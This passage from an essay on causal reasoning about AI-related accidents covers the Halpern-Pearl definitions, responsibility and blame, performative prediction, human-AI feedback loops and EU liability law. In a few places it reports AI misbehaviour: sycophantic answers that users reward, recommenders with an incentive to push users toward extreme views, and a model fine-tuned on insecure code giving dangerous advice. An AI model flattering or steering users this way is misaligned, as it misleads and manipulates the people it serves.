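The square brackets contain interventions, and the statement after them describes the result. AC3 rules out "dropping a match and sneezing" as the cause of a fire.

In the hospital case, X is A and W contains B. AC1 holds because the scan model's error and the delay both happened. If B is set to 0, as if the blood-test model had been right, treatment is on time when A = 0, which satisfies AC2(a), and late when A = 1, which satisfies AC2(b). AC3 holds because A is a single variable. So the scan model's error is a cause of the delay, and by the same argument so is the blood-test model's error. The four omissions in Tempe are causes too, because anything that passes the ordinary but-for test also passes this one with nothing in W changed.

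AC2(b) is there to exclude causes that never got the chance to act. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Let ST and BT stand for their throws, SH and BH for their rocks hitting the intact bottle, and BS for the bottle shattering:

SH = ST

BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)

BS = max(SH, BH)

If Billy does not throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. To make the shattering depend on Billy's throw, we have to remove Suzy's. But AC2(b) then requires the bottle to shatter even if BH keeps its actual value of 0. The bottle doesn't shatter in that case, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

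This works only because the model includes variables for whose rock hit, SH for Suzy and BH for Billy. Without them, the two throws would be indistinguishable. Halpern compares this information to evidence in court about which side of the body a bullet entered. If two AI agents send the same harmful order, investigators need a log of whose order the system carried out.

### Which version is right?

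Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed the definition again. The analyst may now hold other variables at their actual values w* but may not give them new ones:

[X ← x′, W ← w*] not-E

This makes AC2(b) unnecessary. It also changes the answer for the hospital, because the analyst can no longer suppose that one model was right while testing the other. The two errors together are now the cause, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern notes that parts of causes in this version are often what people ordinarily call causes.

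One reason for the change was a puzzle about elections. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. In the 2005 version, only A's supporters are causes of the victory. But if a third candidate, C, is on the ballot and gets no votes, B's two supporters also become causes of A's victory. This is because we can imagine eight of A's supporters switching to C, which leaves A with 9 votes, B with 2 and C with 8. Moving one vote from B to C would then produce a tie between A and C. The 2015 version avoids this absurd result.

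It does not avoid every problem. In another example, an engineer switches a train from the left track to the right, and the tracks rejoin before the station. Most people would say the switch did not cause the train to arrive. But if the model has a variable for whether the train used the left track, an analyst can hold that variable at "no" and imagine the switch in its old position. The train then has no route, so the switch counts as a cause in all three versions. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that such failures are systematic, because the strategy that lets counterfactual accounts handle overdetermination also gives wrong results for switches.

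Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that his is useful. For preventing accidents, which version of the definition we use matters less than the equations. An engineer who knows that L = max(A, B) knows that the patient would have been treated on time only if both models had been right, whether or not we call each error a cause.

A richer causal model can reveal more remedies. Let R = 1 if the hospital requires both flags and R = 0 if one is enough. When R = 0, treatment is late only if both models miss the patient, so L = min(A, B). Changing the rule alone would not have helped this patient, but changing the rule and correcting either model would have. The rule is therefore a cause in the 2005 version and part of a cause in the 2015 version, but an analyst who considers only the two models will not find it.

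### Responsibility and blame

An event either is or is not a cause, but people often want to know how much it mattered. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the effect passes the but-for test for that cause. If someone wins an election 11–0, five other votes have to change before any one vote is decisive, so each vote has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 result, each winning vote is already decisive and has a degree of 1. An event that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

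Each model's error in the hospital has a degree of 1/2. All four omissions in Tempe have a degree of 1, so this measure does not support the NTSB's decision to rank the operator first. The four degrees add up to 4, so they are not shares of a fixed total that a court could use to divide damages.

The measure can also make a careless company look better. If a company makes ten mistakes, each sufficient to cause the harm, each mistake has a degree of only 1/10. But if one manager's decision led to all ten and the model includes that decision, the decision has a degree of 1, because changing it would have prevented the harm.

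Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately from responsibility because blame depends on what people knew. A person's degree of blame is the probability-weighted average of their degree of responsibility over all the situations they thought possible. For example, in a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The person who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

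This distinction helps when a person acts on an AI system's advice. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug on a model's recommendation, and it kills a patient who would otherwise have lived. The doctor's decision has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death. If the doctor reasonably believed that such recommendations were fatal in one case in a thousand, the degree of blame is 0.001. If the developer had warned that the risk was one in twenty for patients like this one, the degree of blame is 0.05. Chockler and Halpern note that what a person should have known may be more important than what they believed. On that view, a doctor who ignored the warning would still have a degree of blame of 0.05.

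Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) also use structural causal models to divide responsibility between people and AI in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*. They object that existing methods tend to blame whoever contributed most to the outcome, so they consider what each party could be expected to know. This seems fairer to a doctor who has little time to check the AI's advice. But somebody has to decide what an AI system should be expected to know, and a developer and an injured patient are unlikely to agree. Such numbers also don't settle moral responsibility, because Chockler and Halpern point out that it depends on people's intentions and the alternatives they had as well.

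### Adding probabilities

The equations so far are deterministic, but a camera in the rain misses some pedestrians and detects others. In a causal Bayesian network, arrows run from cause to effect, and the probability of each variable's values depends on its direct causes. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze et al., 2025) uses such networks to analyse perception in automated vehicles.

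Their first example shows how a correlation can mislead an engineer. Weather affects both how bright an object looks and how well the camera system detects it. From the probabilities they give, we can calculate how often the system misses an object:

| Case | Objects missed |
|---|---|
| All conditions | 5.5% |
| Objects that happen to be bright | 4.8% |
| Every object made bright, in the same mix of weather | 5.9% |

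Bright objects are easier to detect mainly because 82.5 percent of them appear in sunshine, compared with 60 percent of all objects. The last row is an intervention, which leaves the weather as it was:

P(miss | do(bright)) = Σ P(weather) × P(miss | bright, weather)

An engineer who relied on the correlation might brighten every image. In the researchers' example, a safety measure based on the correlation raised the miss rate to 5.66 percent, while one based on the causal model lowered it to 5.39 percent.

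The larger example has two sensors, and the system normally misses an object only if both sensors do. A miss is 9.6 times as likely in heavy traffic as in light traffic, and about 4 times as likely when the object is largely hidden as when it is in clear view. When both conditions occur together, a miss is 32 times as likely. Hidden objects mostly cause one sensor to fail and heavy traffic the other, so the combination removes the protection of having two sensors.

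Heavy traffic also hides objects, so it affects both sensors. About 82 percent of its effect comes through directly influencing the second sensor and only 2 percent through hiding objects from the first. The remaining 16 percent or so appears only when both paths operate together. Standard fault trees treat basic events as independent, so they cannot represent the link between traffic and hidden objects.

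Gansch and colleagues used realistic but invented data, so they have shown what the method can calculate, but not that it makes real vehicles safer. Their networks also describe general tendencies, so they could show that heavy traffic makes misses more likely, but not whether it caused a particular crash.

### How norms pick out a cause

The equations for Tempe treat all four omissions alike, yet most people would name the operator first. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, explain such choices by what people consider normal. They use "normal" broadly, for what usually happens, what morality, law or company policy requires, and how a machine is supposed to work. They cite experiments in which people were more likely to call an action a cause if they thought it was wrong or if it broke a policy.

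Halpern gives the example of a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom is assigned to a patient but forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have treated the patient, so their omissions also pass the but-for test. To exclude them, Halpern and Hitchcock rank possible worlds by how normal they are. When an analyst changes the suspected cause to see whether the effect disappears, the resulting world must be at least as normal as the actual one. A world in which an unassigned doctor steps in fails this condition, so only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause.

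In the Tempe case, a world in which the operator watches the road is more normal than the actual one, because Uber's rules required operators to do so. A world with a second operator, or with Volvo's automatic braking switched on, is more normal only by some other standard, such as Uber's earlier practice or the way ordinary family cars run.

An analyst who ranks worlds by normality uses much the same stop-rule as Rasmussen's investigator, who stopped at something abnormal. Ladkin and Loer had to judge what counted as normal when they examined the crash of an airliner that flew into the ground on a rainy night while the airport's glideslope equipment, which guides an aircraft's descent, was out of service. The darkness, the rain and the equipment outage all passed Lewis's test, but Ladkin and Loer gave them little weight because the crew and the airline had known about and accepted them,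 and the approach procedure allowed for them.

A risky practice can become normal if it lasts long enough. If the standard is what usually happens, the operator's phone use looks less like a cause the more often other operators do the same, even though the equations stay the same.

Halpern acknowledges that an analyst could defeat any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking. He and Hitchcock reply that people can give reasons for and against a ranking, and that the causal structure is objective once the analyst has chosen suitable variables. As with the system boundary in STAMP, a critic can at least see what the analyst assumed. But the choice of variables is also a stop-rule, because an analyst can't identify a cause that the model leaves out. The model of Tempe above, for example, has no variable for Arizona's decision not to require a safety plan, so it can't show that the decision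 was a cause.

### Proving causation in court

The but-for test is perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases, according to Halpern, but courts also use norms. If a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash, it may count as a cause of the death if it fell short of the legal standard, but not if it met the standard and the forces were extreme. A later act can also affect whether an earlier one counts as a cause. If Anne carelessly spills petrol and Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, Anne's act is a cause of the fire. If Bob drops the cigarette maliciously, courts may no longer treat Anne's act as a cause.

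The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test for harms with two sufficient causes. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. The test closely resembles Mackie's INUS condition. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) identified conditions under which a version of the NESS test is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition. Under both the NESS test and the Halpern-Pearl definition, each model's error counts as a cause of the late treatment.

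Victims of AI systems often face a more practical problem, because they have to prove what happened inside a product they cannot examine. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, addresses this for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive. The new one explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court must presume the link in two situations:

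- The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- Technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after the defendant has disclosed evidence, and the injured person shows that a causal link is likely. The court can presume the defect on the same basis.

The directive's recitals give the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. These rules matter more because the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive in 2025.

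The presumptions make a causal link easier to prove, but the directive does not define one. The maker of the scan model could argue that treatment would have been late anyway because of the blood-test model, and the maker of the blood-test model could argue the reverse. If a court accepted both arguments, the patient would get nothing. National courts can avoid this by treating each sufficient cause as a cause. If both makers are liable, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable, so the patient can claim the full amount from either one. The makers can divide it between themselves afterwards, and a degree of 1/2 each would be a reasonable starting point.

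The EU's AI Act uses a broader causal phrase, defining a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including death and serious damage to health, property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems must report such an incident once they have established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The word "indirectly" sensibly covers harm that results from a human decision influenced by the system, as when a doctor relies on a model's wrong reading of a scan.

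The but-for test has no obvious limit. Suppose a chatbot gives somebody the wrong opening hours for a pharmacy, and a car kills them on their second trip there. They would not have died without the error, so by the but-for test it led indirectly to their death. Few people would want the developer to report this as a serious incident. To exclude it, a regulator has to judge which consequences of an error are normal or foreseeable, and the definition of a serious incident includes no method for doing this.

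## Can causal models represent people and AI that adapt to each other?

The equations for the Tempe crash describe a single evening, too short a time for the operator and the software to change each other's behavior, as they could over months. Operators grow complacent about a machine that rarely fails, and the machine adapts to people if developers retrain it on records of what users did.

Standard structural causal models are poorly suited to representing people and AI that adapt to each other. They usually contain no loops and assume modularity, which means that changing the software's equation should leave the operator's equation unchanged.

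Suppose a vehicle's software misses one hazard in 1,000 and the operator catches 90 percent of those misses, so one hazard in 10,000 gets past both. Engineers then make the software ten times better. If the operator's equation stays the same, so that the operator still catches 90 percent of the misses, one hazard in 100,000 gets past both. But if the operator relaxes and catches only half of them, one in 20,000 gets past both, and the vehicle is twice as safe instead of ten times. The engineers replaced only the software's equation, but the operator's equation changed as well.

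### How far a causal relation holds

The philosopher James Woodward's concept of invariance can describe such failures. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argued that a relation is causal if it is invariant, meaning that it would continue to hold when somebody intervenes on the supposed cause. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain. Pulling a spring twice as hard stretches it twice as far, unless it is overstretched. So a relation can be causal even if it is invariant only within a certain range.

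In later work, Woodward used "stability" in a slightly different sense, to mean how well a relation survives changes in background conditions. Suppose an alarm makes operators look up. Engineers can confirm this by sounding it at random. But after weeks of false alarms, operators may ignore it, so the relation is unstable. Each test is also a false alarm, so enough tests could weaken the relation they were meant to measure.

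Adaptation therefore limits how far, and for how long, an engineer can rely on the alarm to make people look up, but it doesn't show that the alarm never had this effect.

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas objected to how economists predicted the effects of a new policy from estimates of people's past behaviour. People had chosen that behaviour under the old policy, and a new policy would give them reasons to change it. In the preceding decades, for example, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher. A government might therefore allow more inflation in order to create jobs. Once workers and firms expect the inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the government gets higher inflation without the extra jobs.

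Lucas's remedy was to model the causes of people's behaviour, such as their preferences and the technology available to them, because a policy is less likely to change these. This helps only if preferences stay the same. The critique also doesn't predict how much people will adapt. This has to be measured, as does the compensation Rasmussen described.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

Some predictions change the outcome they predict. If a bank's model predicts a high risk of default, the bank may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative.

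In ordinary machine learning, developers look for the parameters θ that give the smallest average error on a fixed distribution of data. Here the distribution depends on the model, so Perdomo and colleagues write it as D(θ), the data that result when people use a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces:

θ* = the θ with the smallest average error on data from D(θ*)

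Retraining a stable model on new data leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a company uses a model to forecast how long each repair will take, and technicians pace themselves by the forecast. The average repair then takes 10 minutes plus half the forecast. The company starts with a forecast of zero and regularly retrains the model to predict the latest average. The last column of the table shows what happens if technicians respond twice as strongly.

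| Retraining | Forecast if repairs take 10 minutes plus half the forecast | Forecast if repairs take 10 minutes plus the whole forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| First | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 15 | 20 |
| Third | 17.5 | 30 |
| Fourth | 18.75 | 40 |
| Eventually | 20 | No limit |

In the first case, each retraining halves the remaining gap, and the forecast settles at 20 minutes. In the second, the repair always takes 10 minutes longer than the forecast, so the forecast never catches up.

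The general condition for retraining to settle is

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by a given amount. γ is how strongly the error measure curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly its slope changes. Retraining converges to a single stable point if the condition holds, but can fail to converge otherwise. With squared error, γ/β is 1 in the repair example, while ε is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

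Some loops have no stable point. If drivers avoid every road that an app forecasts as jammed and crowd onto every road it forecasts as clear, their response makes each forecast false. Retraining then switches each road's forecast back and forth between "jammed" and "clear" forever.

A stable model can still do harm. The 20-minute forecast is right on average, but if technicians would take 10 minutes without a forecast, the model has doubled the average repair time. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates the effect of deploying a model from the effect of retraining it. Here, deployment adds 10 minutes and further retraining adds nothing. Perdomo and colleagues' framework can't express the deployment effect because it doesn't include the case in which nobody uses a model. Checking the model's accuracy doesn't reveal the effect either. *Revisiting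 the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

A stable model also does not always have the smallest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose 70 percent of a group would watch a video if the forecast were 50 percent, and each extra point in the forecast raises this share by a fifth of a point. The stable forecast is 75 percent, because 75 percent of the group then watch. A forecast of 83 percent is wrong, because only about 77 percent watch, but its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because more one-sided behaviour is easier to predict. A developer who minimised error while taking the model's influence into account would therefore reward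 the model for making people more predictable.

The theory assumes that people respond to a given model the same way each time, so deploying it twice must produce the same data. But technicians who have learned from last year's forecasts may respond differently to the same model. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the theory makes assumptions about how smoothly people respond instead of describing what they want. The theory therefore applies widely but doesn't explain why a response might change.

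### Causes that leave no correlation

An engineer who wants to know how people respond to a model will probably start with records of what those people did. These records can be badly misleading when somebody is controlling the outcome.

Cruise control opens a car's throttle further when the car climbs a steep hill and closes it on the way down. The car's speed stays almost constant, so the records show no correlation between throttle and speed, even though the throttle keeps the car moving. Throttle and slope are nearly perfectly correlated, even though the cruise control measures only speed.

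In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a simple controller of this kind. The controller's output had a correlation of only 0.002 with the variable it controlled, but −0.999 with the disturbance it counteracted, even though the controller never sensed that disturbance. Running the simulation for longer would not have revealed a stronger correlation with the controlled variable. The better a controller works, the less the controlled variable moves, so there is less variation for other variables to correlate with.

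Many methods for discovering causes from data rely on "faithfulness", the assumption that causally connected variables are correlated unless the structure of the causal graph rules it out. Control systems routinely violate this assumption. A structural causal model can still represent cruise control if the engineer already knows the equations, but learning them from observation is difficult.

People who quietly correct a model's errors are controllers too. Suppose a pharmacy uses a model to transcribe prescriptions, and staff check the results until they think the work is safe:

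| Month | Model's errors per 1,000 prescriptions | Hours of checking | Errors left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 40 | 1 |
| February | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| March | 80 | 160 | 1 |

An analyst could conclude from these records that checking makes no difference, because the number of errors was the same with four times as many hours of checking. The analyst could also conclude that the model's quality doesn't matter. If a manager acted on the first conclusion and stopped the checks, 20 to 80 wrong prescriptions in every 1,000 would reach patients.

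A manager also can't tell from the number of errors left that the staff are running out of time. If an update raised the model's errors to 200 per 1,000 in April and the staff still had only 160 hours, about 120 errors would get through. The manager could have anticipated the problem by watching the hours of checking, which had been rising since January. An investigator who looked only at April might blame the update or the staff, and miss that the staff had already been making up for a worsening model.

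Kennaway describes a test for hidden control. The experimenter disturbs something that ought to change the outcome. If the outcome barely moves, something else is probably counteracting the disturbance, and the experimenter looks for what else changed. At the pharmacy, a manager could add known errors to a batch of dummy prescriptions and see who corrects them. The disturbance has to be small enough for the staff to handle, because an overwhelmed controller no longer behaves normally.

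### Writing the loop out over time

The simplest way to fit a loop into a standard causal graph is to give each variable a date, as with the thermostat earlier. If F is the forecast and Y the length of a repair, the equations for month t are

Y(t) = 10 + F(t)/2

F(t + 1) = Y(t)

No value affects an earlier one, so the usual definitions of intervention apply. These definitions can also distinguish a temporary change from a permanent one. If the company overrides a settled forecast of 20 minutes with zero for a single month, repairs take 10 minutes that month, then 15, then 17.5, and gradually return to 20. If it fixes the forecast at zero permanently, repairs continue to take 10 minutes.

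The graph is only useful if the data are recorded often enough. Kennaway gives the example of a capacitor, an electrical component in which the current depends on how fast the voltage is changing. In his simulation, where the voltage varied at random, readings taken close together showed how the current and voltage were related, but readings taken too far apart looked like independent random numbers. A company that records monthly averages would have the same problem if its users adapted to a model within days. Several rounds of adaptation would happen between two records, so the loop would reappear within a single month.

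The equations also have to stay the same from month to month. Technicians might notice that working slowly in March gets them a more generous forecast in April, and slow down on purpose. That would change the "half" in the first equation, and dating the variables wouldn't explain the change.

### Solving for where the loop settles

Another approach keeps the loop and looks for values that satisfy all the equations at once. For the repairs, F = Y and Y = 10 + F/2, so both are 20. This approach needs only data from a system that has settled, not monthly records.

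*Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) shows that a model with loops may have one solution, several or none for given background conditions, whereas a model without loops always has exactly one. If technicians respond to the whole forecast, the equations F = Y and Y = 10 + F have no solution, which matches the forecast that never settles.

Even when a solution exists, an intervention can destroy it. Bongers and colleagues prove this with a three-variable example that has a natural counterpart in the repair company. Suppose repairs take 10 minutes plus the whole forecast, minus the time a supervisor saves by chasing slow jobs. The supervisor chases harder when forecasts are long, and saves half the forecast:

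Y = 10 + F − S

S = F/2

F = Y

The solution is a 20-minute repair with 10 minutes saved, and the supervisor's varying effort keeps the loop stable. If the company instead gives the supervisor a fixed target of saving 5 minutes per job, repairs take 5 minutes longer than any forecast. The equations then have no solution, and the forecast rises by 5 minutes with every retraining.

If the target is exactly 10 minutes, the amount the supervisor was already saving, Y equals F and every forecast comes true, so the equations have infinitely many solutions. This complicates the use of Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause, which relies on holding other variables at their actual values. That step always gives a definite answer in a model without loops, but here fixing S at its actual value leaves the length of a repair undetermined.

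The system may also never reach a solution of the equations. For example, if drivers avoid roads with long forecast delays, so that the actual delay on a road is 40 minutes minus the forecast, the solution is a delay of 20 minutes. But if the forecast starts at zero and each retraining sets it to the last observed delay, the delay alternates between 40 and 0 minutes. An accident can easily happen during such swings, and a model that describes only the settled state leaves the swings out.

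### Arrows between decision rules

Neither approach represents people changing the way they respond. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, represent such changes with a mechanised causal graph. In this graph, each ordinary variable has a mechanism variable that determines how it responds to its causes. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first changes the second. If the second mechanism is somebody's decision rule, the arrow represents adaptation.

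Their simplest example is a mouse on ice between two squares. It moves in the direction it chooses 75 percent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, so a mouse that chooses right gets it 70 percent of the time. An experimenter then changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left 90 percent of the time. If the mouse doesn't know, it still chooses right and gets the cheese only 30 percent of the time. If it has learned about the change from repeated trials, it chooses left and gets the cheese 70 percent of the time.

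The same intervention therefore has two different effects. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes interventions made before the participants choose their decision rules from interventions made afterwards. An afternoon's test of new driving software shows its effect on operators who still have their old habits, but the company will mostly see its effect on operators who have had time to form new ones.

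Hammond and colleagues show how much this can matter with a simplified model of British home insurance. Insurers attracted new customers with low prices and charged more at renewal, and the regulator proposed to ban the difference. In the model, each of two firms pays £206 to supply a policy that customers value at £296. Switching takes a customer effort equivalent to £38, and 28 percent of customers never switch. The firms know about the ban in advance and use pricing algorithms that maximise profit.

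| | No ban | Ban | Ban and free switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for a new customer | £206 | £250 or £288, depending on the firm | £224 |
| Price at renewal | £244 | £250 or £288, depending on the firm | £224 |
| Average benefit to a customer | £52 | £23 | £72 |

The regulator expected customers to gain overall, but in this model the ban alone costs them about £29 each. A firm that must charge everyone the same price would earn less from its loyal customers if it cut prices to attract new ones, so both firms keep prices high. This is a numerical example of the Lucas critique. The actual market has many firms and runs for years, so the £29 figure is not a forecast of the real ban's effect.

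Mechanised graphs can also show a loop that an ordinary graph leaves out. A recommender system rewarded for clicks may push users towards extreme views, because such users are easier to predict. Earlier researchers proposed rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead, and their graph suggested that it would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a user model from past clicks. How people's opinions shift in response to recommendations therefore affects the user model, which affects what the recommender learns to do, so the incentive remains.

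These graphs need strong assumptions. The modeller has to know what the participants want and how well they pursue it. Kenton and colleagues' main results assume that everyone responds in the best possible way, which the operator in Tempe plainly did not. Hammond and colleagues can represent imperfect reasoning, but someone still has to specify it.

Loops between decision rules can also have several solutions. In one of Hammond and colleagues' examples, a worker decides whether to go to university and an automated system decides whether to hire them. If each responds as well as possible to the other, the worker's expected payoff can be 5, 4 or 3.5, depending on which pattern of behaviour they follow. Predicting which pattern will occur requires a further assumption beyond the model.

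The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes in the graph. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that, in an example like the mouse, Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent only when the graph includes the mechanism variables, although the graphs with and without them represent essentially the same model.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the usual assumption of independent mechanisms fails wherever a mechanism is an agent's decision rule or influences such a rule. But mechanised graphs still assume some modularity. In the insurance model, prices can change, but the firms' aim of maximising profit is fixed. This is the same remedy Lucas proposed, and it has the same weakness. If a recommender changes what its users want, the modeller has to add an arrow for that effect and then assume that something else stays fixed.

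Causal models can represent people and AI that adapt to each other, provided the modeller knows what each side responds to and how strongly. For most AI systems, nobody knows this very well yet.

### Measuring the loop

Experiments have begun to supply some of the missing numbers. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, people judged whether groups of faces were on the whole more sad or more happy. They chose "sad" slightly more often, about 53 percent of the time. An AI trained on their answers chose it about 65 percent of the time. New participants who saw the AI's answers then became more inclined to choose "sad" themselves.

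People influenced each other much less in comparable experiments without AI. Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference to the AI exaggerating the bias in its training data and to people treating its judgements differently from other people's.

Whether such a bias would keep growing depends on the same kind of condition as in the repair example. The AI amplified a lean of 3 points about fivefold, to 15. If it did this every time, the bias would shrink as long as people picked up less than a fifth of the AI's lean in each round. If they picked up more, it would grow until something else limited it. This is a rough guide, because nobody has shown that the factor of five would stay the same. Glickman and Sharot trained an AI on data from people and tested how it influenced people, but did not retrain it on the people it had influenced.

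People can also keep an AI's bias after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment in which 100 participants classified images with help from a biased AI and 99 worked without it. The assisted participants kept making the AI's errors when they later worked alone. If this effect lasts in practice, withdrawing a faulty model won't immediately restore people's earlier behaviour, and the same model won't always produce the same data.

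People's preferences can also strengthen the loop. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues found that flattering answers were common across leading AI models. According to the summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, such answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict, but also made them trust and prefer the AI more. A developer who trains on users' approval, as OpenAI partly did with its GPT-4o update, would be rewarding this flattery despite its effect on users. The study provides evidence that the AI's answers affect users. How strongly users' approval affects the next model depends on how each company trains, which outsiders can rarely observe.

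A company could measure more of the loop by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on an older model, or on none, for several rounds of retraining. Comparing the groups would show the effect of deployment, which the model's accuracy doesn't measure. The comparison would be imperfect because users in the two groups talk to each other and read the same things online, so the new model would also influence some people who don't use it.

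## Can constraints, structures and dispositions be causes?

In the causal models discussed so far, anything that can take different values can be a cause, including a braking system that is off and a second operator who isn't there. Many philosophers find this too permissive, because a missing operator exerts no force and an incentive or a social structure is not an event at a particular moment. Absences, incentives and structures often appear in accident reports, so it matters whether they are causes in the same sense as a stuck valve.

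### Missing safeguards

The philosophers Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe argued that a cause must pass something, such as momentum, to its effect. In Tempe, the SUV passed momentum to the woman. Volvo's disabled braking passed nothing to her, so on this view it did not cause her death.

Jonathan Schaffer replied that many ordinary causes work by taking something away. Pulling a gun's trigger moves a catch that was holding back a compressed spring, and no energy from the finger reaches the bullet. Many trucks use the same arrangement for safety. Air pressure holds back a powerful spring that would otherwise apply the brakes, so a bad leak stops the truck. It would be strange to deny that the leak caused the truck to stop.

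In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Ned Hall concluded that people use the word "cause" for two relations. One is production, as when the SUV injured the woman. The other is dependence, which the but-for test checks. A missing safeguard is a cause only in the second sense, but dependence is what matters for preventing accidents. However, an effect depends in this sense on countless absences, including a fence that nobody built and a third operator whom nobody considered hiring. An investigator who names a missing safeguard should therefore state who was supposed to provide it and why anyone should have expected it.

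### Triggering and structuring causes

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (2004), he defines a triggering cause as an earlier event or condition that the effect regularly follows. A structuring cause is an event that causes the trigger to produce that effect. In his example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Ross, in *Causal Constraints in the Life and Social Sciences*, describes an older example of Dretske's, in which a wire connects a switch to either a bell or a lamp. Flipping the switch controls when something happens, and moving the wire controls whether it is a ring or a light.

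Most cars with automatic braking brake hard in an emergency, but engineers had programmed Uber's vehicle to start the one-second delay instead. A timeline of the last six seconds leaves out both that decision and the disabled braking.

Training is a structuring cause of what a learning component does. When a model fine-tuned on insecure code gives a user dangerous advice, the user's question triggers the answer, and the fine-tuning is why that question leads to that answer. An investigator with access to the logs can find the question quickly, but if the developer blocks only that question, the model will still give bad answers to other questions because of its training.

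An investigator can apply the distinction by asking, at each step of a timeline, why one event led to the next, and recording who set up that connection and when. The investigator still needs a stop-rule, because structuring causes have causes too. For example, Uber's engineers chose the delay because they worried about false alarms, and an investigator could then ask why the alarms were so unreliable.

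### Limits that hold

Alicia Juarrero, a philosopher who studies complex systems, thinks that philosophers have wrongly modelled all causes on colliding billiard balls. Juarrero (2000), in *Dynamics in Action*, argues that constraints are causes too, because they change the probabilities of what the parts of a system will do. A context-free constraint makes some outcomes likelier than others. A context-sensitive constraint makes one part depend on another. English spelling has both kinds. Some letters are more common than others, and after "tio" near the end of a noun, the next letter is very unlikely to be "a":

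Context-free: P(a) ≠ 1/26

Context-sensitive: P(a | tio) ≠ P(a)

Such rules reduce the number of ways to arrange letters, but without them there would be no words. Juarrero concludes that constraints can create possibilities as well as remove them. Similarly, traffic lights stop drivers from entering a junction whenever they like, which allows a busy junction to handle more cars.

An outcome can depend on a constraint even though the constraint does not produce it. The usual objection to calling constraints causes is that they only limit what happens, as riverbanks guide a river while gravity moves the water. Amin, in *The Philosopher's Error*, traces this objection to the view that a cause must actively bring about its effect or carry something to it. The same view ruled out missing safeguards as causes, and Hall's distinction between production and dependence answers it here too.

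Ross develops this answer with medical examples. A blood clot that forms in a large leg vein can travel to the lungs and block a vessel there. The clot determines whether there is a blockage, while the layout of the veins determines that it happens in the lungs and not in the liver or the brain. If the veins led elsewhere, the damage would occur elsewhere, so the layout is a cause by the interventionist standard. According to Ross, a causal constraint has four features:

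- It limits the possible outcomes.
- People regard it as external to the process it limits.
- It is harder or slower to change than other factors.
- It guides the outcome without triggering it.

Uber's one-second delay fits this description. It ruled out hard braking for that second whatever the sensors detected, and it stayed the same throughout the drive. It also shows that "constraint" has two meanings in discussions of accidents. In STAMP, constraints are limits that somebody ought to enforce, and accidents happen when nobody does. The delay was a limit that contributed to the crash by working as its designers intended. An investigator should look for both unenforced limits and limits that contribute to an accident by working as intended.

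Ross thinks people overlook constraints because they change slowly and are hard to change, which makes them seem like background. Ross also says that constraints affect things without being affected by them, as a blood vessel directs blood without being shaped by it. This is doubtful over longer periods, even for blood vessels, since arteries widen after weeks of increased blood flow. It is more doubtful for organisations, where a rule against using phones limits operators less each time somebody breaks it without consequences. An investigator therefore has to check whether a constraint was still working on the day of the accident, not just whether it was in the manual.

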